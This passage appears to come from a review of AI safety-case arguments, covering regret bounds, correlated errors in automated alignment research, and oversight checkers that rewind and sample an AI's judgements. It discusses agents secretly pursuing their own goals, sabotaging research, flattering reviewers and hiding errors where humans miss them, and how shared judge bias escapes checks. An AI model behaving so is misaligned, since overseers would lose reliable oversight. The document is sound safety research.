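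The crossover may come much sooner, because the factor of $k$ in the first term is larger than necessary. If $k$ copies of a learner take turns, each gets its feedback before its next turn, so its regret is of order $\rho\sqrt{T/k}$. The total across all copies is of order $\rho\sqrt{kT}$. Using this as the first term, the two terms are equal, at 10,000 each, after a million decisions.

The second term is an approximation gap, like the one left by ten content filters that all miss the same abuse. More retraining cannot reduce it, because retraining uses the same debates and judges and so reinforces their mistakes. An agent that keeps making these mistakes does not meet the no-regret condition when compared with the aligned system.

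Developers can reduce both terms in the formula. Retraining twice as often halves the first term without changing the second, while better judges or a better debate protocol lower only the second. Tighter limits on what the agent can affect reduce both terms by lowering $\rho$, so the locked-down data centre is at least as important to the argument as the learning theory.

The regret bound supplies the first term. It lets developers argue that each decision can do little harm and that retraining is fast, both of which they can partly control and measure. Otherwise they would have to argue that an agent that did well in training will do equally well on whatever it encounters later. This is an improvement, though the bound is still a conjecture for neural networks. The bound does not help show that $e$ is small. If $e$ were 0.3, the first term would be the same and the agent could be wrong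 almost a third of the time.

### High stakes and shared mistakes

If one decision can cause a catastrophe, claim 4 is false by definition, and claim 3 also fails because retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. Agents that ask a mentor for help are designed so that their total added risk tends to zero, whereas the total permitted here keeps growing forever. One of the team's ideas is to generate many candidate actions and train on them before the agent carries any out. They think this might repair claim 3 but would only partly repair claim 4. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

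Mistakes in research may be more dangerous than they look. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which three of the sketch's four authors co-wrote a year later, considers agents that study how to make their own successors safe. The agents' research produces an estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is too high, the company may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. A mistake in any one step may have done little harm, but the decision to act on the research's conclusion has an enormous $\rho$.

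Bowkis and colleagues argue that such mistakes are likely even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Much of the work requires judgements in which people make systematic errors, such as how far an experiment on a small model applies to a large one. Training an agent to win human approval on these tasks concentrates its errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

The errors are also correlated, because the agents share weights and training data and the studies share assumptions. Suppose ten studies each have an even chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If they are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about one in a thousand. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance can be as high as one half. Debate protocols combine subclaims by deduction and have no good way to account for this correlation. Bowkis and colleagues, three of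 whom also wrote the sketch, are less worried about the shift from training to deployment, partly because online learning is a promising remedy. The regret bound thus addresses what they now regard as the easier part of the problem.

Automated research is easier to trust when a benchmark can show whether it worked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that correct one known fault at a time, such as deception or flattery. The paper targets these faults partly because existing tests can measure success, and it contrasts this work with tasks where flawed human judgement would let errors through. The safety case is meant for tasks of the latter kind, where developers can't estimate $e$ directly as they can when such tests exist.

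### Proofs that do not depend on training

Irving and Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a research organisation that announced its plans in 2026. According to the announcement, guarantees that training converges to safe behaviour exist for some reinforcement-learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove such guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It also warns that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach its equilibria, even if those equilibria are safe.

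In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that nobody could yet prove, even in a toy setting, that AI systems can reliably supervise themselves as they get stronger, and that there was still no good solution to arguments whose flaws neither side can find. The theorem for prover-estimator debate is consistent with this, since it assumes that an honest prover has stable arguments and knows the answers. Irving also said that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, so experiments with them reveal little about the behavior of much stronger debaters.

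*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of equilibrium. It considers a long computation that depends on many individual judgements, and requires that the result stay the same if a small share of them change. An AI defending a false result must then misreport more than that share, and a checker can catch it by sampling. If more than 5% are misreported, the chance that 100 randomly chosen judgements are all correct is below 0.6%. The checker also returns the AI to a saved state between questions, so that its answer to one cannot depend on the others. In an experiment where an image classifier supplied the judgements, the checker needed a median of about 76 of them, compared with up to 67 million for running the whole computation.

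This limits the chance of accepting a false result regardless of how the AI was trained, as long as the checker controls the machine it runs on. Guan and colleagues need neither claim 1 nor a regret bound for this. They assume the judgements are correct, so a bias shared by all the judges would pass every check. Requiring robustness also excludes many ordinary arguments, including any mathematical proof that a single false step would invalidate.
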